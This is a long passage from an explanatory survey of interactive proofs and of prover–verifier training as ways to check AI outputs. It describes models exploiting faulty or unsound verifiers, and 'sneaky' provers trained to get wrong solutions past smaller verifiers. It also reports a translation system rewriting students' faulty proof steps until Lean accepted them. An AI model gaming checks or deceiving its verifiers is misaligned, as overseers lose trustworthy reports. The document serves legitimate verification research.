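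Babai and colleagues explain the result in terms of games. A PSPACE problem can be posed as a game in which one player tries to establish a claim and the other looks for the move that refutes it. In an interactive proof, a verifier that asks random questions replaces the second player. The verifier doesn't need to find the worst question, because once the problem is translated into polynomials, nearly every question exposes a false claim.

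Computing the honest answers may take a great many steps. According to the MIT notes, the prover in Shamir's protocol needs at least 2^(S log S) steps to prove the result of a computation that uses S units of memory. This can be exponentially more than the computation itself took. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum reduced the prover's work with a protocol known as GKR, which applies sumcheck to a circuit layer by layer. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. The verifier's work grows roughly in line with the length of the input plus the number of layers, so the verifier saves the most work on computations that can run largely in parallel.

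In the permanent protocol, the honest prover only has to compute other permanents, so Lund and colleagues point out that a program for computing permanents can act as the prover for its own answers. If the program passes, its answer for the given matrix is almost certainly right. If it fails, it must be wrong on some matrix, though not necessarily that one. This check doesn't require an estimate of the program's average accuracy.

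### A second prover

A single prover can adapt each answer to everything the verifier has asked so far. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed using several provers that may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin. Two provers can do everything that a larger number can.

The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random and asks the second prover the same question. The second prover doesn't know what else the first was asked, so its answer can depend only on that one question, and its possible answers form a fixed table. If the first prover gives 100 answers and any of them differs from the table, the verifier detects this with probability at least 1%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chance of never detecting it falls to about 0.004%. Cross-checking thus gives the verifier answers that don't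 depend on the other questions, which self-correction had to assume.

The verifier can now use a table far too long for anyone to read, by looking up a few entries of its choice. Babai and colleagues proved that this extends interactive proofs from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. But the guarantee holds only if the provers can't communicate during the questioning. If they can, they can coordinate their answers as a single prover would, and the verifier can check no more than it could with one prover.

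### Settling for less than full soundness

Many practical systems relax the strict requirement of soundness against every possible prover. An argument system provides only computational soundness, meaning that no polynomial-time prover can get a false claim accepted with more than a small probability. Convincing proofs of false claims may exist, but finding one would require breaking a cryptographic code or solving an equally hard problem.

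In return, the proofs can be much shorter. Suppose a prover wants to show that a puzzle has a solution, and the solution is a million characters long. ZKProof (2020), a cryptography standards group, notes strong evidence that interactive proofs cannot in general be much shorter than the solution. Arguments can be, and some achieve this by combining sumcheck with cryptographic commitments. But the guarantee then depends on an unproved assumption about what is hard to compute, and on the prover having too little computing power to overcome that difficulty.

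Many argument systems also need no interaction. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover applies a hash function to its messages so far and uses the random-looking number it produces as the verifier's next draw. The prover can then write the whole proof alone, but a dishonest prover can also search for a draw that lets it cheat. If one false polynomial leads to a draw that would expose it, the prover can try another without anyone knowing. With three variables of degree 2 and a field of 2⁶¹ elements, a prover that made a trillion attempts a second would succeed after about two weeks on average. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the same search would take more than a billion billion years.

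Even with a large field, a protocol can be vulnerable when a hash function replaces the verifier's coin tosses. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a widely studied GKR-based argument system that is also used in practice. For every choice of hash function, they could construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about its output. They could also rewrite any circuit so that it computed the same function but allowed a proof of whatever output they wanted. Earlier attacks had worked only on protocols designed to fail. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considered the result exciting in theory but too contrived to lead to practical attacks. The attack does not affect the interactive version of the protocol, where the verifier tosses real coins.

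Another way to relax soundness is to require the verifier to reject only claims that are far from true. In a proof of proximity, the verifier reads a small part of the input and is guaranteed to reject only if the input differs from every valid input in more than a stated fraction of places. Some such concession is unavoidable when the verifier reads so little. If it reads 500 random entries in a table of a million, it will almost certainly notice if 1% of the table is wrong, but it will miss a single wrong entry 99.95% of the time.

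Babai and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied sumcheck to a table of values instead of a formula. If the table agrees with a low-degree polynomial in all but a small fraction δ of its entries, the final check, which reads one random entry, adds at most δ to the soundness error. But the guarantee then covers the sum of the polynomial's values, not the sum of the table's entries. These can differ because the sum uses only the entries at 0/1 inputs, which are a tiny part of the table, and every one of them could differ from the polynomial.

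Whether closeness is good enough depends on the subject. A seven-edit bug like those of Hammond and Adam-Day changes only 0.7% of a 1,000-character program, so a proof of proximity that tolerated 1% would not have to reject the program. The remedy is to encode the input first, for example with low-degree polynomials, so that any small change to it affects most of the encoded version. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, describe the most famous result of this kind, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). It shows that one can encode any mathematical proof so that a verifier who inspects only a constant number of places, however long the proof is, will probably catch an error.

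### What natural language lacks

These methods can apply to AI-written programs when the claim is precise enough. For example, a program returns a correctly sorted list for every 100-bit input exactly when a sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms, one for each input on which it could fail, is zero. Sumcheck can establish this in principle, though the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation.

Suppose instead the claim is that the program does what the customer wanted, or that a summary of a medical report is fair. Self-correction would require disguising this question as random questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original. Nobody knows how to do this for such claims, because they have no known equivalent of adding a random r to the input. One can reword the question, but a misleading case usually stays misleading when reworded, and nothing ensures that the new version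 resembles the cases on which the judge was tested.

Sumcheck would require breaking the question into parts whose answers must add up exactly, so that a prover who lies about the whole must also lie about a part. People do break down arguments in this way, but a judgement of fairness is seldom the sum of judgements about single sentences. Even when an argument divides into steps, a false argument may differ from a sound one in only one step out of a thousand, which a random check will usually miss. Polynomials spread such a difference over nearly every point of the field, but no known encoding does this for the meaning of a text.

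Finally, sumcheck ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial, without trusting the prover, at a random point that usually has no meaning outside the algebra. A person can judge whether a particular summary is fair, but not when the bits that encode it are replaced by numbers such as 5 and 3. The proof of IP = PSPACE requires a formula for every step of the computation, so it fails when one of the steps is a human judgement.

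## Models that prove each answer to a fixed verifier

Some tasks have exact specifications, and for these a trained model can act as the prover. Soundness holds whatever the model does, but completeness is guaranteed only for the honest prover, and a trained model will not match that prover on every input.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) combines a worst-case guarantee for the verifier with an average-case guarantee for the model. The verifier is a fixed, hand-written program with a proof that it is sound on every input. The model's ability to convince the verifier is averaged over a distribution of inputs. The paper appeared at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

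A self-proving model receives an input, gives an answer, and replies to the verifier's questions about that answer until the verifier accepts or rejects. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this verification takes place each time someone uses the model. Most research on learned provers instead uses verification to train them.

### From verifiability to correctness

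Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability, b, as the probability that the verifier accepts the model's own answer when the input comes from a stated distribution. An accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

b = Pr[accepted and correct] + Pr[accepted and wrong]

The first term cannot exceed the probability that the model is correct. The second cannot exceed the soundness error s, because on every input a wrong answer passes with probability at most s. Therefore

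Pr[correct] ≥ b − s

If a model has a verifiability of 96% and its verifier has a soundness error of 1%, the model is correct at least 95% of the time. High accuracy does not guarantee high verifiability, since a model could answer every question correctly and never produce a valid proof.

Because the definition of b does not depend on the correct answers, developers can estimate b by running the verifier on new inputs without an answer key. This gives them a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

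If the inputs change, b may fall, and the bound on accuracy falls with it, but s stays the same.

### What a user with one answer gains

Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but Bob cannot tell whether his question is among the 10% it gets wrong. Asking for an explanation may not help, because the model might argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

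Suppose instead that the model proves its answer to a verifier with a soundness error of one in a million. If 42 is wrong, the verifier accepts it with at most that probability, however unusual the question. Bob does not need to know how the model was trained, because soundness holds against every prover, even one with access to the verifier's code.

As with any verifier, an accepted answer is less certain when few answers pass. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, and a fraction b of answers pass over a distribution of questions, then wrong answers make up at most s/b of the accepted ones. For example, if s is one in a million and b is 50%, at most two in a million accepted answers are wrong.

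If the verifier rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues suggest generating another or finding a better model. The verifier could wrongly accept an answer on each new attempt, so it may have to repeat its checks to keep the overall risk low.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. In an example from Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, a model has to find the GCD of 92 and 78. It answers 2 and gives the numbers −11 and 13 as its proof. The verifier checks two things:

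1. The proof produces the answer: −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = −1,012 + 1,014 = 2.
2. The answer divides both inputs: 92 = 2 × 46 and 78 = 2 × 39.

The division shows that 2 is a common divisor. The sum shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 92 and 78 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 2.

The verifier rejects every wrong answer, so the soundness error is zero. If the model outputs 1 as the GCD, 1 divides both numbers, but 92 and 78 are even, so no sum of their multiples equals 1. If it outputs 4, the coefficients −22 and 26 give the right sum, but 4 does not divide 78.

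The verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. An honest prover can find −11 and 13 with an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps track of the remainders. The verifier sends no questions to the prover in this proof system, so experiments with the system test whether a model can learn to write proofs, but not whether it can handle an interactive protocol.

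### Two ways to train the prover

A transcript records the model's answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies. Transcript Learning uses transcripts that the verifier has accepted to train the model to reproduce the prover's part, one token (a word or piece of text) at a time. Given 92 and 78, for example, the model learns to continue with 2, −11 and 13.

This training raises the model's agreement, the probability that its answer and replies exactly match the transcript when it is asked the same questions. The verifier accepts any exact copy, so verifiability is at least as high as agreement. It may be much higher, because a claim can have many proofs. For 92 and 78, for example, the numbers 28 and −33 work too, since 28 × 92 − 33 × 78 = 2.

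Transcript Learning requires accepted transcripts. If the honest prover is efficient, as in the GKR protocol, developers can run it on sample inputs. Otherwise they may be able to choose a proof first and build a problem to fit it. Suppose the model has to produce prime numbers p together with the factors of p − 1. Factoring a large number is hard, but developers can start from the factors. For example, they can multiply 2, 3 and 7 to get 42, add one, and check that 43 is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such problems may learn patterns in how developers constructed the problems instead of a method that works on other inputs.

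Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) does not need an honest prover. The model answers an input and replies to questions from a copy of the verifier. Training makes the transcript more probable if the verifier accepts it and does nothing otherwise. Amit and colleagues prove that the average update points in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. But RLVF requires a model that already produces some accepted proofs, so they propose starting with Transcript Learning and improving the result with RLVF.

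They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a widespread way to train language models, as an implementation of RLVF. Paradise adds that the verifiers in such work have "rarely been provably sound", so models could exploit them, as happened in the training runs with faulty verifiers.

For Transcript Learning, Amit and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. The expected verifiability reaches at least 1 − ε if the number of training transcripts N satisfies

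N ≥ 4C²B₁²B₂² / ε²

Here C is the largest number of tokens in a proof, B₁ bounds the size of the parameters of some sufficiently good model, and B₂ bounds how sharply the model's log-probabilities change with its parameters. Halving ε or doubling C requires four times as many transcripts.

The theorem assumes that agreement is a concave function of the parameters, so that gradient ascent cannot get stuck below the maximum. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that this is not generally true of neural networks. The theorem also requires that some parameters achieve agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. This rules out an honest prover that tosses a coin to choose between two valid proofs, because no model could match its choice more than half the time. No such theorem exists yet for RLVF. If training fails for any of these reasons, the model will convince the verifier less often, but the verifier's soundness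 does not depend on training.

### Correct answers without valid proofs

Amit and colleagues trained a language model with 6.3 million parameters to find the GCD of pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
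| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The annotations are intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm. For 92 and 78, they include the remainders 14, 8, 6 and 2. The model writes out such steps before its proof, and a simple program removes them before the proof goes to the verifier. The model proved more answers than it could have by only carrying out the algorithm for as many steps as the annotations show, including some for pairs that need more steps.

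Each annotated run in a series of comparisons took about 75 minutes, while the RLVF run took more than a month on a single graphics processor. Verifiability was also a few percentage points higher when the experimenters wrote the numbers in bases with more distinct prime factors, although the choice of base does not affect the mathematics or the soundness of the verifier.

Since the soundness error is zero, every accepted answer was correct, but so were most of the rejected ones. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, although only 1.2% of all answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. With annotations, it rejected 4.0% of answers when 1.4% of all answers were wrong, so about two thirds of the rejected answers were correct. A rejection shows only that the model did not prove its answer. If people had to review every rejected answer,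 they would have about ten times as many to review with plain Transcript Learning as with the annotated version.

### Which tasks have a suitable verifier

In principle, the approach covers any task with an interactive proof, which includes every problem in PSPACE. Amit and colleagues also extend it to approximate answers. If the task is to count the primes below a given number, for example, the verifier may only have to reject counts that are off by more than a stated amount. Someone still has to specify the task exactly, write a verifier for it and prove that the verifier is sound. So far, each verifier has needed its own trained model. Paradise lists as an open problem whether a single model could learn to convince a class of verifiers.

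A proof assistant provides a single verifier for a very wide range of mathematical claims. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, a person or a model states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof. A program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models, and such models can now produce very long proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

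The kernel itself must have no exploitable bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026). It also passed an outdated version of a second, independent kernel, which had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The AI model Claude had written one of them and proved it consistent, though compiler bugs could still affect it.

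### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses what its author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n of at least 3. This fails because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

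That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The paper also audits 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 statements including duplicates. Automated checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong.

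AI now translates many statements into formal language, and its average accuracy can be high even when its error rate is also high on the cases that matter most. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts found that it misrepresented 40 of 1,155 steps overall (about 3.5%), but 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile the faulty step, so the system kept revising its translation until the error was gone, and Lean then checked a step the student had not written.

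Checking translations is difficult too. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches in a set of problems with known errors, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Human experts do better on short statements, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the theorem's exceptional cases, and it describes an AI system's proof as the best evidence that the statement was right.

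The formal statement may also cover only part of a written paper. Xena reports that, of 290 mathematical results OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow differs from the written proof it accompanied. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement but does not check the written argument.

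The soundness error does not include the risk of a wrong specification, and repeating the verification does not reduce that risk. Suppose a program is meant to sort lists, but its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this specification, and a sound verifier will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the verifier cannot detect that this requirement is missing.

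## Training a verifier to minimise its worst-case loss

A hand-written verifier needs an exact specification, which people rarely have for a programming task described in ordinary language. A verifier can instead learn from examples with known answers how to question the prover, and Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that this is the best way to extend interactive proofs to large AI systems. The verifier's soundness depends on its training, which has to reward it for being hard to fool on every input and not just for being right on most inputs.

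### Who commits first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced a game in which prover and verifier are both neural networks. The prover sees an input and sends one message, and the verifier answers yes or no. Training rewards the verifier for the right answer and the prover for "yes", whether or not "yes" is right:

verifier's loss = average of −log(probability the verifier gives to the right answer)

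prover's loss = average of −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

The players therefore cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones. Training should bring them to an equilibrium, where neither can lower its loss by changing its own strategy. Whether that equilibrium is useful depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

A small example shows why. The verifier has to guess a hidden bit from the prover's message, and the prover wants it to guess 1. The prover can send the token "1" only if the bit is 1, and the token "0" only if the bit is 0, but it can send a blank in either case. In the ideal protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever it can, and the verifier guesses 1 only when it receives that token.

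Suppose the prover has to commit first. If it always sends "1" when the bit is 1, the verifier learns that a blank means 0. The prover does better by always sending a blank, which leaves the verifier to guess. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to this result. They named the failure "flood the zone", after the disinformation tactic.

If the verifier commits first to accepting only the token "1", the prover's best response is to send that token whenever the bit allows it. If both choose at once, the ideal protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the messages and the prover sends nothing useful, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the verifier sees the input before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that input, and no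 protocol develops.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a solution in which one player commits first and anticipates the other's best response. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of their game in which the verifier commits first are exactly the complete and sound protocols, if a perfect protocol exists and the verifier commits before seeing the input. A verifier with a worse protocol could lower its loss by switching to a perfect one, because the prover would respond with valid proofs.

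The researchers tested the idea on ten-by-ten grids of coloured squares, where the verifier had to detect a plus sign of a certain colour. The verifier could see only part of the grid, but the prover could send it a message indicating where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier scored a perfect 1.0 for resisting false claims from the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero against both.

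Searching for false proofs tests a verifier better than measuring its accuracy during training. A verifier can score well in training by detecting an accidental difference in style between messages for true and false claims, which a new prover's messages may not have. Anil and colleagues note, however, that there might still be false proofs that their searches missed.

### When no perfect protocol exists

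In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) objected that many classification problems have no perfect protocol when the message has to be short. In their game, the verifier, Arthur, has to classify an image from a small part of it. Merlin chooses a part to help Arthur find the right class, while Morgana chooses one to mislead him. Arthur does not know who chose the part he sees, and he may answer "don't know".

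Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and all of them contain sea and sky. With Merlin alone, Arthur could learn a code in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". He would score well on patches that reveal nothing about the class. Morgana can exploit the code by sending him the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" to both patches, so Merlin has to send something that distinguishes a boat from an island.

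If Arthur fails with Merlin or is fooled by Morgana on at most a share ε of the images, even against the strongest possible Morgana, then by the theorem the parts Merlin chooses completely determine the class on some set containing at least 1 − ε of the images. This guarantee is worst-case over provers and average-case over images, and the exceptions can matter. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a set of images on which Arthur fails only one time in seven, although each feature Merlin sends appears equally often in both classes.

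Hammond and Adam-Day found a related weakness in the one-message game. The theorem of Anil and colleagues requires a protocol with no soundness error, and such protocols cover only problems in NP. Once the verifier may make some errors, a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium of the game, and an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system. (A valid system is one whose completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1.)

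In their example of a valid system that is not an equilibrium, the claim is that a number from 0 to 3 is odd. The verifier accepts the honest prover on every odd number and accepts even numbers at most five eighths of the time. On the number 2, the prover can raise its chance of acceptance from three eighths to five eighths by changing its message. The system is still valid because its soundness error already allows for this, but it is not an equilibrium because the prover's strategy is not its best response.

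Their example of an invalid equilibrium contains a mistake, because when the number is 3, the prover could switch to a message that the verifier always accepts. But a simpler case shows that the problem is real. Suppose a verifier can divide its runs between two procedures. The careful one is right 75% of the time on every claim, so its two errors add up to 0.5 and it is valid. The quick one is always right on common claims, which make up 99.9% of cases, and always wrong on the rest. The average logarithmic loss is lowest when the verifier uses the quick procedure 99.6% of the time. It is then right 99.9% of the time on common claims but wrong 99.7% of the time on rare ones. If the rare claims include both true and false ones, its two errors add up to almost 2.

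### The nip game

To prevent this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the averages with maxima and let the verifier ask questions over many rounds. They call the new game nip, for neural interactive proof. Let W₁ be the highest probability that the verifier rejects any true claim, and W₀ the highest probability that it accepts any false one, both with the current prover. The losses are

prover's loss = W₁ − W₀

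verifier's loss = W₁ + W₀

The prover lowers its loss by defending every true claim well and by making the verifier accept some false claim as often as possible. If the prover has found the most deceptive strategy, W₀ is the soundness error. A verifier that commits first and anticipates this response therefore minimises the sum of its completeness and soundness errors. In the example with two procedures, this verifier would always use the careful one.

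Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, if a problem has any valid proof system, its valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-led Stackelberg equilibria of the nip game. "Approximate" means that each player's loss is within a certain tolerance of the best it could achieve. The tolerances are wide enough to admit every valid system, including one whose verifier has errors that add up to 0.99, which is barely better than deciding by a weighted coin. Repeating the protocol would still reduce these errors, because the error bounds hold on every input, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, guarantees that both fall below 1% only after about 92,000 runs.

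With an unlimited prover and an efficient verifier, nip covers every problem in PSPACE, like classical interactive proofs. A version with two provers, mnip, extends this to NEXP by letting the verifier question them separately. Another version also trains the prover to reveal nothing except whether the claim is true, which might help prevent someone from copying a model by questioning it.

These theorems identify the right objective for training but do not show that training will achieve it. Training would have to minimise the verifier's maximum loss over all inputs, most of which are not in the training data, against a prover's best response that nobody can compute exactly.

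### Learning about the worst input from a sample

The simplest approach is to minimise the average loss on the training examples and hope that the worst case improves too. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this works under two conditions:

- Worst-case uniform convergence: with enough examples, the worst loss in the sample is close to the worst loss over all inputs, for every strategy the players might learn.
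- Robustness: the strategy with the lowest average loss on the sample has a worst loss on that sample within some margin ρ of the lowest achievable.

With enough data, the learned strategy's worst-case loss then exceeds the best possible by at most ρ + ε, with high probability.

The convergence condition holds if nearby inputs always have similar losses and the sample leaves no large gaps. Suppose inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by at most 0.1 when the input changes by 0.01. The formula in the proof shows that 917 examples are enough to estimate the worst loss to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. If each input is ten such numbers, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ examples.

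Programs lack even this smoothness. If a verifier accepts both a correct program and a copy with a bug introduced by seven edits, its loss goes from zero to its maximum within those seven edits. Estimating its worst loss to within 0.1 by this method would require sampling practically every program.

The robustness condition holds if inputs with close to the worst loss are never very rare. For example, if inputs with a loss within 0.1 of the worst always make up at least 5% of cases, a verifier with an average loss of 0.01 has a worst-case loss of at most 0.01/0.05 + 0.1, or 0.3. But if one unusual input fools the verifier and similar ones do not, the average loss may barely rise. Hammond and Adam-Day accept that the conditions do not always hold and that minimising the worst-case loss is intractable for very complex real problems.

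They also propose adding an adversary to the game as a third player that picks one true and one false claim. Its reward is the sum of the verifier's error probabilities on the two. The prover's and verifier's losses then use these two claims instead of the maxima over all inputs. If the adversary always finds the worst claims, the new game has the same equilibria as nip, with the verifier committing first and the prover second.

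Training the verifier against an adversary replaces the maximum loss over all inputs, which nobody can compute, with the highest loss that a trained model can find. The adversary may miss the worst input, in which case the loss it finds understates the true worst case. The method also requires a way to establish which claims are true. For code, one can plant a bug and confirm it with a failing test, but for a claim that a report is fair, someone would have to decide whether the claim is true before the verifier could learn from it.

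Another approach still averages over problems but protects against anything a prover might write about each one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that check solutions step by step. Because a model can revise a rejected solution and try again, the paper defines a "trustable" verifier as one that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution.

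The amount of data this takes depends on how many correct solutions the verifier has to accept. If the right verifier is one of a million candidates, finding a verifier with an average error of at most 1%, with 99% confidence, takes about 1,842 labelled solutions. If each training problem comes with all of its few approved solutions, and the verifier has to accept only those, the number of examples needed for a trustable verifier also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But if each problem has many correct solutions, and the verifier must accept most of them after training on only one per problem, the number of examples may grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Even a trustable verifier can fail on a small share of problems, so it does not protect against someone who can choose the problem.

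### Letting the prover adapt

The verifier should judge a change in its strategy by the results after the prover has adapted. Suppose honest provers usually cite line numbers, so the verifier begins to accept every answer that cites them. Its accuracy rises at first but falls when the prover starts citing line numbers for faulty programs too.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore propose a faster inner loop for the prover, which takes large or frequent steps towards its best response while the verifier changes slowly. The verifier's update also corrects for how the prover's strategy will shift. Tanner Fiez and colleagues had earlier shown that such updates very probably converge near a local equilibrium if they start close to one and the verifier's steps become small enough relative to the prover's.

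The exact correction requires inverting a matrix with an entry for every pair of the prover's parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) is an approximation that takes less computation because it replaces the inverse with a step size, but it may not converge. Other methods restore convergence, though again only to a local solution. A local equilibrium rules out gains only from small changes in strategy, so it doesn't guarantee soundness, which has to hold against every prover.

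Anil and colleagues looked for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, without using an inner loop for the prover. In their hidden-bit experiment, they updated the verifier five times for every prover update. They relied on tests with a frozen verifier to find out whether the equilibrium was a good one.

### Graphs and planted bugs

Hammond and Adam-Day first compared the games on pairs of small graphs. The prover's network had more layers than the verifier's, so it could distinguish graphs that the verifier could not. With nip, the verifier learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly, while the other games brought no improvement. This task suits nip because the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. The verifier cannot ask questions in the one-message game, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. Interaction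 helped most when the verifier's network was too small to solve the task alone.

The more realistic experiment used APPS, a set of Python problems with human-written solutions and tests. For each of 4,877 problems, the researchers took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in one of them. The buggy program had to be valid Python but fail at least one test. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, with messages of up to 150 words. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger prover might find weaknesses in the verifier that GPT-4o missed.

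Both models went through eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round they held a batch of conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on all the conversations so far in which that model had earned a reward. Every game modestly improved accuracy over a verifier trained alone. Nip and mnip gave the largest gains, at around 11%.

The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. This measure can detect only errors that recur reliably with the trained provers. Most of the games did much better on it than the lone verifier, and mnip did best. After training, the lone verifier was nearly always right on some programs and nearly always wrong on others, so repeating its check would have helped little. Most of the verifiers that questioned a prover did not develop this pattern.

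However, expert iteration also strengthened some verifiers' bias towards rejecting programs. Suppose a verifier accepts only 10% of programs, whether or not they are correct. Given 50 correct and 50 buggy programs, it will rightly accept 5 and rightly reject 45. If the next round of training uses only the conversations with right verdicts, 90% of them end in rejection, and the verifier learns to reject even more. This happened to both the lone verifier and the verifier in debate, a game in which two provers argue for opposite answers. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate suffered because it is easier to argue that a program contains one bug than that it contains none.

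To correct this, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the right answer in 80% of conversations at first, falling steadily to none. This "stabilised" training raised the lone verifier's accuracy considerably, so part of the 11% gain may have arisen because training without it held the lone verifier back. Stabilised training raised mean accuracy in some games and lowered it in others, but it reduced the share of cases that the verifier always got wrong in every game, especially in debate.

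None of these trained verifiers has the guarantee in the theorem. The graph experiment trained each player separately with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the adversary or the methods for finding Stackelberg equilibria. The code experiment used no reinforcement learning and selected conversations by whether individual verdicts were right, which rewards average performance. The results therefore show that questioning a prover can improve a rough measure of worst-case performance even when nothing in the training targets the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety, and their 2025 conference slides say that training algorithms still need much progress. The guarantees are also missing in *Trust but Verify* (2026), where ready-made language models question each other without further training to decide whether to answer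 or abstain.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) to make a model's reasoning easier to check. Their prover solved school mathematics problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier was a much smaller model. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds and then trained the prover against it.

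The game worked less well when the reward prioritised whether a solution was right or wrong, as the role required, over how convincing it was. The researchers suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

With the more successful reward, later verifiers took longer to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with three kinds of newly trained sneaky prover. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round four. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. The researchers stress that three attacks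 are far from a complete test. Even their definition of soundness covers only provers of the same type as the helpful one.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on less optimised ones. Training with the verifier kept solutions as easy to judge as before, but achieved only half the gain in correctness. The paper calls this loss of performance a legibility tax. Sneaky solutions, which are wrong but written to convince the verifier, became harder for people to judge in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training that makes honest solutions clearer can therefore also produce a model that is better at deceiving people.

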